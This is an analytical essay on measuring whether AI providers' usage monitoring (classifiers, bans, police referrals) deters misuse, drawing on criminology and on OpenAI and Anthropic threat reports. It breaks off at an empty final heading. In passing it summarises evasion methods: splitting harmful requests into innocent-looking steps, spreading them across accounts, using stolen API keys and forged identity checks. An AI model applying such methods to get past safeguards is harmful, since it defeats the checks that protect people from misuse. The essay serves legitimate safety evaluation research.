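# How to measure whether monitoring of AI use deters misuse

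## What usage monitoring is and why safety claims rely on deterrence

Usage monitoring means recording and reviewing what users ask an AI model and acting against those who break the rules. The action may be an on-screen warning, a suspension, the loss of the account or, occasionally, a report to the police. Monitoring is now common among companies that offer AI models, and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google all do it in some form. It helps them stop a dangerous answer before a user sees it, shut out people who have shown bad intentions, and learn how attackers work.

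Monitoring may also deter misuse, meaning that people do not attempt it because they expect the provider to catch them and expect to suffer for it. Deterrence differs from blocking, which stops an attempt as it happens, and from removal, which takes away a known misuser's access (criminologists call that incapacitation). Of the three, only deterrence affects people the provider has never noticed. This makes it very hard to observe, but also attractive to anyone writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk stays below a stated level.

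Suppose 1,000 people a year would each try once to get a model's help with a serious crime, and filters would stop 95% of them, leaving 50 who succeed. If monitoring deters half of the 1,000, the number who succeed also halves, to 25, provided that the people deterred were as likely to get past the filters as the rest. If all 500 were beginners whom the filters would have stopped anyway, 50 people still succeed. A safety case therefore needs evidence of both how many people monitoring deters and how likely those people were to get past the filters.

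### How a provider monitors its users

Monitoring starts with software because there is too much traffic for staff to read it all. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) lists the company's tools: classifiers (programs trained to sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of files already on a list. The tools analyze how an account behaves as well as what its user types.

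Some of this software acts at once. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes biology filters that run across every product using the company's most advanced models. If a response looks unsafe, the filter blocks it, and this also triggers an automated review and, where needed, a human one. The user sees immediately that the answer was blocked, but learns of the review only later, if at all.

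How much data a provider keeps depends on the product, and sometimes on how the customer pays. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, last updated in August 2025, covers Vertex AI, a service through which businesses use Google's models. Google may log a customer's prompts only when its classifiers detect suspicious activity, and it may store them for up to 30 days. This logging does not apply to customers billed by invoice. Other customers can apply for an exemption, and if Google grants it, the company stores no prompts from their account. The classifiers may still run on such traffic, but reviewers would have little to read afterward. To test a claim that "Google's monitoring" deters misuse, a researcher would first need to know which product and billing arrangement it refers to.

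There is another gap when a business builds its own app on a provider's model. The provider deals with the developer and can't tell who is using the app unless the developer identifies them. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material) asks developers to tie every upload to a user and to send a "safety identifier" with requests, which can help OpenAI detect abuse. The app's users may not know whose model it runs on, let alone that the provider may be monitoring its use.

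Staff then review what the software has flagged. At OpenAI, trained reviewers read the surrounding conversation and check for patterns over time, because the automated systems can pick up a worrying signal without capturing what the user meant. The reviewers may find a violation, pass the case up for closer study, or dismiss it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports results from two early users of an image classifier that OpenAI released in November 2026. The company invideo AI found that one flagged case in four led to a ban, while reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. Neither figure is a detection rate, the share of misuse attempts that the monitoring finds, because neither counts the cases that the classifier missed.

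Penalties escalate, and the steps differ by subject. Newsroom America reports that people who look for child abuse material in ChatGPT get a warning that interrupts the attempt, explains the consequences and points to sources of help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours. Repeat violations can bring longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities. For violence, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes a similar scheme that OpenAI announced in late October. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on hurting someone, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several such endings. Business customers can get gentler treatment. Google Cloud staff may first ask the customer for an explanation, and suspension may follow if the customer does nothing about the problem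 or if the abuse is severe or repeated.

A ban has little effect on a person if the provider cannot recognise them when they come back. OpenAI says it may close a banned user's other accounts and take steps to stop new ones. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them that the American non-profit keeps up to date, recommends a stronger measure, which is to make users verify their identities before they can reach a model in production. The catalogue also includes cases that give reason to doubt these measures. In one, criminals used stolen credentials to reach models hosted in the cloud and built a relay through which they could offer that access to others. A ban in that case falls on the owner of the stolen account. In another, a seller offered criminals a tool that forges identity documents and selfie videos to defeat the checks at cryptocurrency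 exchanges and similar services.

The most serious response is a report to the police, and the threshold again depends on the subject. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not specified a target, a means and a time. For biological misuse, its 2025 statement said only that it "may" notify them in egregious cases. American law, however, requires providers to report child abuse material. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page records 126,597 reports between January and June 2026 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which reviews such reports and sends them on to police forces. Several reports can concern the same user, according to OpenAI's child-safety reporting, so the number of people involved is smaller.

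### Deterrence and perceived risk

Deterrence theory goes back to Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century. It treats a would-be offender as someone weighing a gain against a risk. In its barest form, a person goes ahead if

G > p × L

where G is what they hope to gain, p is the chance, as they see it, of detection and punishment, and L is what the punishment would cost them. Criminologists call p the certainty of punishment and L its severity. They add a third element, speed, on the reasoning that a penalty months away weighs less on the mind than one that arrives tomorrow.

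Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed the research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and found much more consistent support for a deterrent effect of certainty than of severity. In theory the two are interchangeable, because doubling either one doubles the expected loss. Nearly all of the support for certainty concerns the chance of apprehension, and much less of it the chance of punishment after an arrest. Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary reached a similar view in *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), finding good evidence that more police reduce crime and weaker evidence that harsher sentences do. But extra officers may reduce crime either by deterring people or by arresting offenders who then cannot offend, and crime figures alone do not separate the two effects. The same difficulty arises with AI monitoring.

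A higher chance of getting caught deters people only if they have something to lose, so the criminology doesn't imply that AI providers should simply catch more people and ignore what happens to them next. The studies behind it come mostly from settings where getting caught is already serious, with an arrest, a possible criminal record and a family to tell. Losing a chatbot account may not be serious at all. In an invented case, a replacement account costs a misuser $20 in money and trouble. Raising the perceived chance of a ban from 10% to 90% increases the expected loss from $2 to $18, which would hardly stop someone planning a poisoning. If the same person puts the cost of a police investigation at $100,000, raising the perceived chance of one from 0.1% to 1% increases the expected loss from $100 to $1,000.

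The p in the formula is a would-be misuser's guess at the provider's detection rate, which they have no access to. They base this guess, the perceived risk, on warnings, news stories, forum posts and their own past luck. Only perceived risk can deter, and it can differ greatly from the actual risk. In *The Missing Link in General Deterrence Research* (2005), Gary Kleck and colleagues compared what residents of large American counties believed about punishment with the actual levels there and found almost no relation between the two.

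A classifier that nobody has heard of deters nobody, however many attempts it blocks. People might also be deterred quite well by a stern notice with little behind it, until they found out. Evidence that monitoring works well technically is therefore weak evidence that it deters. Providers have a good reason to keep quiet about their safeguards, since details help people get around them, and OpenAI says it withholds sensitive details of its biological defences for that reason. The new ChatGPT warnings target people's beliefs about monitoring directly, by telling a person in the middle of an attempt that the system has detected it and what may follow.

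Experience also changes the belief. A user who gives up after the shock of a ban is deterred by their own punishment, which criminologists call specific deterrence. General deterrence is when people hold back because of what they think happens to others. OpenAI's bans could produce specific deterrence, since the company tells most users directly when they have broken its rules. They can produce general deterrence only if other people hear about them.

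### What a caught user can expect

Some of that news became public in July 2026, when the Wall Street Journal published an investigation into how ChatGPT had handled questions about poisons and biological weapons. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates the investigation to 25 July and links the queries to an upgrade of the chatbot the previous summer. Pearl (2026) summarises the findings in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. Hundreds of users worldwide had asked such questions, most of which OpenAI said were about poisons. Specialists who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities.

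OpenAI told the Journal that it refers queries of this sort to the police when it judges them to be credible, real-world dangers. That position is consistent with its published policy, and most of the people involved may have been curious, writing fiction, or testing the system. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that the company had no legal duty to report them. Still, anyone with worse motives who followed the story could learn that the usual penalty (L) for asking a chatbot how to make a poison was losing the account. They could also learn that OpenAI does notice such questions, which bears on the probability of detection (p). Nobody has measured which of these two lessons people took from the story, or who took them.

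On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no count of arrests or charges. The referrals concerned possible violence, but it is unknown whether any involved poisons or pathogens.

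One case that OpenAI linked to shows how serious the consequences can be for a user. A farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo was accused of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that the man is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

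A caught user could face anything from a blocked answer to weeks in custody, and has little basis for guessing which. This uncertainty could strengthen or weaken deterrence. Some people will imagine the worst, while others will reason that 200 referrals in three months is a tiny number for a service of ChatGPT's size. A study that asked users about "the risk of being caught" without specifying what they were caught doing and how they would be punished would mix these beliefs together.

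### Who claims that monitoring deters

MITRE gives the plainest general statement that monitoring can deter misuse. One of the defences in its catalogue (AML.M0024) is to log the inputs and outputs of AI models and, for AI agents, the intermediate steps, the tools they use and the data they access. MITRE gives detection and mitigation as the main purpose, but adds that logging "can discourage adversaries who want to remain undetected".

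MITRE claims only that logging "can" discourage adversaries who care about staying hidden, which leaves out people using stolen accounts and people who don't mind losing their own. It also attributes the effect to logging being switched on, but logging could discourage people only if they know or suspect that it is on. The entry had no references in the official data file as of July 2026, although many others in the catalogue do. The claim is a reasonable conjecture by security specialists, so a safety case that cited it as evidence would be relying on an assumption.

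AI companies are more reserved about claiming deterrence than one might expect. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six steps in its team's work: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt (by banning the accounts involved), strengthen and share. Deterrence is not among them. OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) that it had banned a group of Russian accounts promoting a fake think tank, and described its aim as to "detect, investigate, disrupt and expose" such operations. Neither its April 2026 account of bans and police referrals nor its 2025 statement on biology claims to deter anyone.

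Of the providers' own products, OpenAI's November 2026 warnings about child abuse material come closest to being described as a deterrent. *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* calls them "interventions that interrupt harmful behavior", which means stopping something already under way. But Newsroom America reports that Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania advised on their design, and he had independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages. OpenAI evidently hopes the warnings will also deter people, but it has not published how many they have deterred.

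These differences in wording matter because the claims need different evidence. OpenAI says that its police referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and it can support that claim with cases that include a named place, an arrest, and a plan that went no further. One good case is enough to show that disruption sometimes happens. Deterrence is harder to document because a person who thinks about asking, remembers that someone might be reading, and closes the window leaves nothing for an investigator to find.

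A safety argument can rely on deterrence implicitly. If it uses the number of misuse attempts seen on a monitored service as a general estimate, it assumes that whatever deterrent effect the monitoring has will be present elsewhere too. The estimate may be too low for a product whose traffic the provider barely retains, or for the monitored service itself after users learn that bans rarely lead to anything worse.

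### The counterfactual

To say that monitoring deters misuse is to compare what happened with a counterfactual, which is what the same people would have done with the same model over the same months if nobody had recorded or reviewed their use. The deterrent effect is the number of misuse attempts in the counterfactual, minus the number that actually occurred, minus the number that bans prevented. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so it has to be estimated.

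Providers have lists of the users they caught, but a long list is weak evidence that monitoring works, because everyone on it is someone the monitoring failed to deter. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, assuming that each person makes one attempt and the provider bans everyone it detects.

| Invented scenario | Would try without monitoring | Try despite monitoring | Detection rate | Users banned | Share deterred |
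|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good detection, no deterrence | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 0% |
| Good detection, strong deterrence | 5,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 80% |
| Poor detection, no deterrence | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10% | 500 | 0% |

The provider sees 500 bans in all three cases. A test with planted prompts might reveal the detection rate. If it showed a rate of 50%, 500 bans would mean 1,000 attempts, which would rule out the last row. The top two rows would both remain possible, and they lead to completely different conclusions about deterrence. To tell them apart, the provider would need to know how many people would have tried if nobody had been watching, which logs don't record.

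More detailed reporting will not fill that gap by itself. OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, which will cover, among other things, how effective its safeguards are. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to particular metrics. Even a complete set of referrals, bans and interrupted chats, broken down by country and offence, would describe only people who went ahead with misuse. To learn about those who did not, researchers would need a comparison with users, products or periods that the monitoring did not cover.

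## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

The claim that monitoring reduces misuse can refer to five effects, only one of which is deterrence. Any of them can lower misuse on a provider's service, so whoever tests the claim has to decide beforehand which one they mean.

### Five effects

The effects are easiest to tell apart by what the would-be misuser does. The table shows what happens to 1,000 invented misuse attempts that people would have made on one provider's model in a year if there were no monitoring. We assume that all of them would have succeeded.

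| Effect | What the would-be misuser does | Attempts (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Could still try, but gives up the idea because they expect to get caught | 100 |
| Displacement | Takes the request to another model | 60 |
| Blocking | Tries, and a filter stops the attempt | 140 |
| Removal | Would try again, but has lost the account | 50 |
| Adaptation, or no change | Goes ahead, perhaps on a smaller scale or with more care | 650 |

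The provider has 350 fewer completed misuses, but only 100 of those are due to deterrence. Another 60 were attempted elsewhere. If those succeeded, the total across all models fell by at most 290, because some of the people the provider blocked or banned will also have tried another model. The provider could truthfully announce that monitoring had cut misuse of its model by 35%. Many readers would take this to mean that a third of misusers were deterred, when the true figure is 10%.

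Subtracting bans doesn't solve the problem. Of the 1,000 attempts, 790 still took place on the service (140 blocked and 650 completed) and bans prevented 50. People chose not to make the remaining 160 on this model, but they made 60 of those elsewhere. The provider can't use its own logs to separate those 60 from the attempts that people didn't make anywhere.

Models refuse many requests whether or not anyone reviews the logs, so the 140 counted as blocked should include only attempts that the model would have answered without the monitoring filters. The 140 should also include people who gave up after a week of blocked answers, because they ran out of patience and were not necessarily afraid.

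*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument largely on the time misusers would lose. It describes how a developer could estimate the hours needed to get around its safeguards and compare them with the hours a misuser would be willing to spend. To account for bans, the developer lets testers who would have lost their accounts carry on working, and adds a time penalty based on how long a separate team needs to get past the identity checks. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of losing an account. But someone who never starts because they are afraid of the police spends no hours, so a developer would need other evidence to count them.

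To estimate how much misuse removal prevents, a provider has to guess how often banned users would have tried again. Criminologists face the same problem with prisoners. The US National Academies' review *The Crime Prevention Effects of Incarceration* cites a 1970s survey in which Californian inmates who had committed robbery reported a median of 5.1 robberies a year and a mean of 42.4. The mean is so much higher because a minority committed a great many. An estimate of the robberies prevented by locking up one more person is therefore about eight times higher if it uses the mean instead of the median. Removal also prevents less misuse if someone else takes the banned user's place. Police in Milwaukee made 94 drug arrests at one street corner within three months in the mid-1990s, and the market there continued to thrive. Similarly, a scam company that loses an employee's account can presumably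 give the work to somebody else.

Monitoring can look more effective than it is when users adapt to avoid detection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, describes its members' practices in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, which warns that users can evade some classifiers by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking steps or spreading it across accounts. If 200 of the 650 completed misuses in the table went undetected in this way, the provider would count only 450 and conclude that misuse had fallen by 55%.

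People also adapt for reasons unrelated to the provider. IT Brew (2025) reports that misusers caught by OpenAI had been deleting em-dashes from AI-written text before publishing it. This hides the use of AI from readers but not from OpenAI, which still has the original text.

Some misusers adapt to monitoring by cutting down rather than stopping. If a fraudster goes from ten requests a week to five, the number of attempts falls by 50%, which a researcher might call deterrence, but the number of misusers stays the same. Both counts are useful, but a claim has to specify which one it refers to.

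### General and specific deterrence

Specific deterrence, which acts on people who have faced a penalty themselves, is easier for a provider to study than general deterrence, because the provider knows which users it has warned or banned. Warnings provide better evidence of it than bans do. A banned user who never comes back may no longer want to misuse the model, or may only lack access to it. Warned users keep their accounts, so if they go on to make fewer misuse attempts than similar users who received no warning, loss of access cannot be the reason, although some of them may have moved to another model.

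Punishment does not always have the intended effect. The National Academies committee found little good evidence on how prison affects later offending, but that evidence pointed to either no effect or an increase. The finding doesn't apply directly to chatbot bans, because prison can make people lose their jobs and introduce them to other criminals, which a ban does not do. Still, it means that evidence of general deterrence can't be used as evidence of specific deterrence.

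Stafford and Warr (1993), in *Reconceptualization of General and Specific Deterrence*, argued against separate theories of general and specific deterrence because many people experience both. People learn from their own punishments and other people's, they held, and also from the times when they or others went unpunished. Suppose a user asks nine prohibited questions without consequence and gets a warning after the tenth. The warning may frighten them, but the first nine questions gave them reason to think the risk is low. A survey could find that warned users fear detection less than other people do, because they had tried more often and mostly succeeded. To avoid misreading such a result, researchers would have to ask about unpunished attempts as well as punished ones.

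### Separating deterrence from removal

Changes in sentencing pose the same problem as extra police, since a fall in crime could come from deterrence or from removal. *Using Sentence Enhancements to Distinguish between Deterrence and Incapacitation* (Kessler and Levitt, 1998) separates the two by studying Proposition 8, which California's voters passed in 1982. The law lengthened sentences for repeat offenders convicted of certain serious crimes, most of whom would have gone to prison anyway. Suppose it turned a five-year sentence into a ten-year one. The offender would spend the first five years in prison under either rule, so the longer sentence prevents no additional crime by removal during that time. If crime falls in those years, people must be responding to the threat of a longer sentence.

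Kessler and Levitt compared crimes that the law covered, such as robbery and burglary of homes, with crimes that it exempted, such as theft and burglary of other buildings. They compared the gap between the two groups in California with the gap in the rest of the United States. In their working paper, they estimated that covered crimes fell by more than 10% in the first year. In the version published in 1999, they estimated a fall of 4% in the first year, growing to 20% within five to seven years. Only the first-year figure isolates deterrence, because by the later years the law was keeping people in prison who would otherwise have been released.

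In *Proposition 8 and Crime Rates in California* (2006), the criminologists Webster, Doob and Zimring noticed that the study used data only from odd-numbered years. Figures for 1981 and 1983 alone cannot show whether a fall in crime between them began before or after the law. When Webster and colleagues added the missing years, using monthly data from California's nine largest cities, they found that crime had turned downward in January 1981, well over a year before the law, and that the decline did not speed up afterward. They also doubted that the exempt crimes were similar enough to the covered ones to serve as a comparison.

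Levitt replied that a general decline did not matter because he and Kessler had relied on relative changes. They had argued that covered crimes fell more than exempt crimes in California, and that this pattern differed from the rest of the country after the law but not before. He was right that a decline affecting both groups equally cancels out, but the comparison is still biased if covered crimes were already falling faster. The economist Steven Raphael analysed the question in the same year and sided with the critics. Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, describe the exchange and conclude from the wider literature that longer sentences have at best a modest deterrent effect. The 4% estimate is therefore doubtful, though the reasoning behind it remains useful.

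A later study had similar trouble. Many states added prison time for crimes committed with a gun, and the economist David Abrams found that gun robberies fell afterward. Roodman (2017) reran the analysis in *Deterrence Is De Minimis*, a review for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy. He switched from annual to monthly figures, changed the method for filling gaps in the data, and doubled the share of the population covered to 80%. He could then no longer clearly distinguish the fall from a decline that was already under way.

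Measuring over short intervals also helps keep removal out of the estimate. David Lee and Justin McCrary studied young people in Florida around their eighteenth birthday, when they become liable to adult penalties. They knew ages to within days or weeks, so they could look for a drop in offending before the longer sentences could reduce it by keeping people in custody, and they found almost none. An earlier study by Levitt had reported a large drop, but it measured age in whole years, and Durlauf and Nagin think a year is long enough for removal to have contributed.

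An AI provider could borrow Kessler and Levitt's idea by starting to report to the police some of the users it already bans. It would ban the same people as before, so additional bans could not explain an immediate fall in attempts. Displacement still could, and it may have affected the Californian study too. If burglars switched from homes to shops, burglaries in the exempt category would have risen and made the law look more effective than it was.

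### Different misusers, different fears

Even a sound estimate of deterrence applies only to people like those studied. People who are merely curious probably have the least reason to persist when monitored. Someone who wonders how a nerve agent works gains little from the answer, may not want a stranger reading the question, and can look up the basics elsewhere. Monitoring might deter many such people without preventing any harm, because few of them would have acted on the answer.

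Fraudsters have more to gain and can treat a lost account as a business expense. OpenAI (2025) linked a set of accounts used to write malware to one Russian-language operator, who was managing several at once. Fraudsters may also not need AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that was trying to make its existing operations more efficient and less error-prone. If fear of detection drove that network away from ChatGPT, it could go back to writing its own messages. Misuse of the model would fall, but the number of victims might not change much.

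Some covert operators seem to worry little about who might be reading. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence campaign whose operators had ChatGPT polish internal work reports that revealed how they thought about their own security. People working for a government have little to fear from their own police, though they may not want publicity. The same report covers an influence operation, probably of Russian origin, that had returned after an earlier disruption and was using ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese operator who also used more than one AI model. This probably reflects what each model is good at rather than fear of monitoring, but it means such groups already have other models they can use.

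People who want to kill on a large scale matter most to a safety case, and evidence about them is the scarcest. Clymer and colleagues focus on the "novice actor", someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They count a misuse attempt only when this person spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, so one attempt could involve hundreds of requests to a model. A person like this may not care about prison, particularly if they expect to die, but may care a lot about the police arriving before the plan is complete. Anger, a desire for revenge or a belief in their own brilliance could also stop them from weighing the risk. The National Academies committee lists all three among the limits of deterrence. A cautious planner could instead use a model that runs on their own computer.

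These differences can make an average misleading. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 9,000 of 10,000 attempts come from curious people, 990 from fraudsters and 10 from people planning mass harm. If monitoring deters half of the curious people and nobody else, attempts fall by 45%, but all 10 of the most dangerous ones remain.

### A template for a testable claim

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for controlling access to the computing power behind advanced AI, makes a typical vague claim. It argues that tying access to verified identities, declared purposes and auditable records creates a system that "deters misuse". It then says this ensures high-risk users "are blocked or flagged", which is a different effect. A chatbot company could make the same claim about its own identity checks and logs.

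If the company introduced both at once, misuse might fall because some people could not pass the identity check. A cleaner test would include only users who have already passed the check and change only what happens to their records. The table gives one such claim, with invented details.

| Element | Testable version (invented) |
|---|---|
| Change in monitoring | Staff who review a chat for fraud can now see the user's verified name and pass it to the police. Filters and rules on bans stay the same. |
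| What users know | Every user has to read a notice about the change before their next chat. |
| Population | Adults who had a verified account on the day of the notice |
| Outcome | Attempts to get help with defrauding someone, per 1,000 of those adults |
| Period | Weekly figures for the six months before the notice and the twelve months after |
| Comparison | Verified users in similar countries where the change comes a year later |
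| Size of effect | At least 20% fewer attempts than the comparison group's trend would predict |
| Result that would refute it | The 95% confidence interval for the reduction lies entirely below 20% |

Fixing the population on the day of the notice matters because the notice may cause some people to leave. If those who leave are mostly law-abiding users who dislike surveillance, the rate of misuse among those who remain will rise even if nobody misbehaves more than before. The weekly figures from before the notice show whether misuse was already falling. Webster and colleagues found this problem in California, where the decline had started too early for the law to have caused it.

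The follow-up lasts twelve months because the effect of a new threat can wear off. In 1967 Britain made it a crime to drive with more than a set level of alcohol in the blood. Deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights fell noticeably but soon began to rise again. Roodman cites H. Laurence Ross, who studied drink-driving laws. Ross thought the publicity had led drivers to overestimate their chances of getting caught, and that they gradually learned the truth. In 1970 the police were giving one breath test for every 2 million miles driven. A study of only the first few months would have made the law look far more effective than it turned out to be.

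The last two rows prevent the company from treating every possible result as a success. A 95% confidence interval is, roughly, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If it ran from a 1% to a 9% reduction, monitoring would probably have had some effect, but the claim of a 20% reduction would be wrong. If it ran from a 5% increase to a 35% reduction, the test would have been too small to settle whether the claim was right, and the company could not count the result as support.

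The company should also commit to every row before it sees any results. Abrams looked at two kinds of law and two kinds of crime, and only one of the four combinations produced a statistically significant effect. Roodman points out that the paper stressed this result in its abstract and conclusion. A provider with dozens of categories of misuse and several kinds of warning would have far more opportunities to find a fall in misuse by chance.

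## Choosing a measure of misuse that monitoring does not distort

The template above measures attempts at fraud per 1,000 users, but a provider can count only the attempts it detects. In the simplest case,

recorded cases = attempts × detection rate

and a change in monitoring can alter both numbers on the right. Suppose a provider hires more reviewers and tells its users so. Attempts fall from 1,000 to 700, while the detection rate rises from 20% to 40%. Recorded cases then rise from 200 to 280. Misuse has fallen by 30%, but the provider's own figures show a 40% increase.

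The error can also go the other way if misusers learn to hide.

| Invented case | Attempts | Detection rate | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring improves and deters | 1,000 → 700 | 20% → 40% | 200 → 280 |
| Misusers hide | 1,000 → 1,000 | 20% → 10% | 200 → 100 |
| Misusers hide and grow in number | 1,000 → 1,300 | 20% → 10% | 200 → 130 |

In the third case the provider would report a fall of 35% while misuse rose by 30%.

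A provider that doesn't know its detection rate can still work out how much this matters. If the rate after the change could be between 20% and 60%, 280 recorded cases could represent anywhere from 467 to 1,400 attempts. If there were 1,000 attempts before the change, misuse might have fallen by more than half or risen by 40%.

A comparison group doesn't solve the problem, because detection improves only in the group whose monitoring changes. The claim in the template avoids part of the problem because users face a new threat while the filters that detect misuse stay the same. Even then, users who take the threat seriously may start to disguise their requests.

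### The study of 832 banned accounts

Real provider data are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic had banned more accounts, but the study includes only those with enough detail to map onto ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of the techniques that hackers use. These accounts yielded 13,873 observations of malicious activity. The study also gives each user a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage.

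The share of users who scored medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that more attackers are using AI and that they are moving toward riskier work. They concede that better detection may have contributed to the increase. The invented figures below show that either better detection or deterrence could account for the whole increase.

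| Invented scenario | Low-risk attackers (detected) | Higher-risk attackers (detected) | Higher-risk share of those detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 1,000 (200) | 500 (100) | 33% |
| Second half: more higher-risk attackers | 1,000 (200) | 1,250 (250) | 56% |
| Second half: better detection of higher-risk attackers | 1,000 (200) | 500 (250) | 56% |
| Second half: monitoring deters low-risk attackers | 400 (80) | 500 (100) | 56% |

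In the last row, the total number of attackers has fallen by 40%, but the published percentage looks just as alarming as in the other two rows.

Guru and colleagues have other evidence that attackers changed. Requests for help with finding accounts on a network rose by 8.9%, and requests for help with building tools such as malware fell by 12%, which suggests that more users had already broken in somewhere. But this evidence comes from the same selected accounts. The risk score also draws partly on Anthropic's own classifiers, so updating them could change people's scores even if their behavior has not changed. Since the study, Anthropic has adjusted its classifiers to catch the techniques associated with high scores, and for that reason alone a repeat of the study would probably find more high-risk users.

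### No malicious cyber activity found on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and includes a finding that is easy to mistake for evidence of deterrence. All of the cyber cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable models, Fable and Mythos. The only misuse of any kind that it found on those two models was a case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers.

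Deterrence is one possible reason. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) explains that Anthropic keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, even where it had agreed by contract to keep nothing. An attacker might well avoid Fable because of that, but attackers kept using Anthropic's other models, which it also monitors. If fear of the extra monitoring kept them off Fable, it displaced them to other Claude models.

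Anthropic points to the effect of blocking when it says that safeguards greatly reduce what the models will do for an attacker. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that certain requests to Fable 5 about hacking, biology and chemistry go to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead. According to company guidance quoted by Constellation Research, the conversation then stays with Opus unless the user switches back. Someone who tried to misuse Fable could therefore appear in Anthropic's records as a misuser of Opus.

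Few people could have misused Mythos 5, because Anthropic offered it only to a small group of vetted organisations. But at least one criminal group wanted that sort of access. Anthropic describes Russian-speaking extortionists who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to get into an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt failed, but monitoring had not deterred them from trying.

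There was also little time to misuse Fable, because the public could use it for little more than two of the nine months that the September report covers. According to an Anthropic notice that Willison (2026) reproduces, the company released both models on 9 June, suspended them on 12 June to comply with US export controls, and restored access on 1 July.

Finally, Anthropic may have missed some attackers on Fable. Several of those it caught on other models used stolen API keys, the codes that let software draw on a paying customer's account, so their activity appeared to be the customer's. One politically motivated hacker did this for a month, mixing his requests with those of the keys' owners. The report would not include attackers who used stolen keys on Fable and hid their activity better.

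To help choose between these explanations, Anthropic could publish how many malicious requests Fable passed to Opus and how often its monitoring catches planted test attacks. Many malicious requests would point to blocking. If there were few and the monitoring caught most of the planted attacks, deterrence would be more plausible, though a lack of interest in a new and expensive model could also explain the low number. Forrester cites Anthropic's figure that the handover happens in under 5% of sessions, but this includes harmless requests because Anthropic set the filter to be cautious.

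### Counts of bans and disrupted networks

Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the next six months (Anthropic's August 2025 update) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic's July 2026 update). The early fall is not evidence of deterrence, and the later rise does not mean that misuse grew sixteenfold, because Anthropic also gained users, changed its detectors and may have counted more kinds of violation. The 2025 pages mention only breaches of its usage policy, whereas the 2026 page adds breaches of its terms of service and its rules on which countries people may use Claude from. The 2026 total may therefore include people who were banned because of where they live and had not tried to harm anyone.

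Some bans are also mistakes, so recorded cases include false alarms as well as detected attempts, and a more sensitive classifier can increase both. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals, up from about 4% in late 2024. Either the company made more mistakes or its reviewers became more lenient.

Counts of disrupted networks depend even more on the provider's own effort. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. A company with twice as many investigators would presumably find more. The count also depends on whether the company treats two groups of accounts that share a server as one network or two. Such counts do establish a minimum amount of misuse. In this case, at least 40 groups misused OpenAI's models despite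 the monitoring.

### Four remedies and their weaknesses

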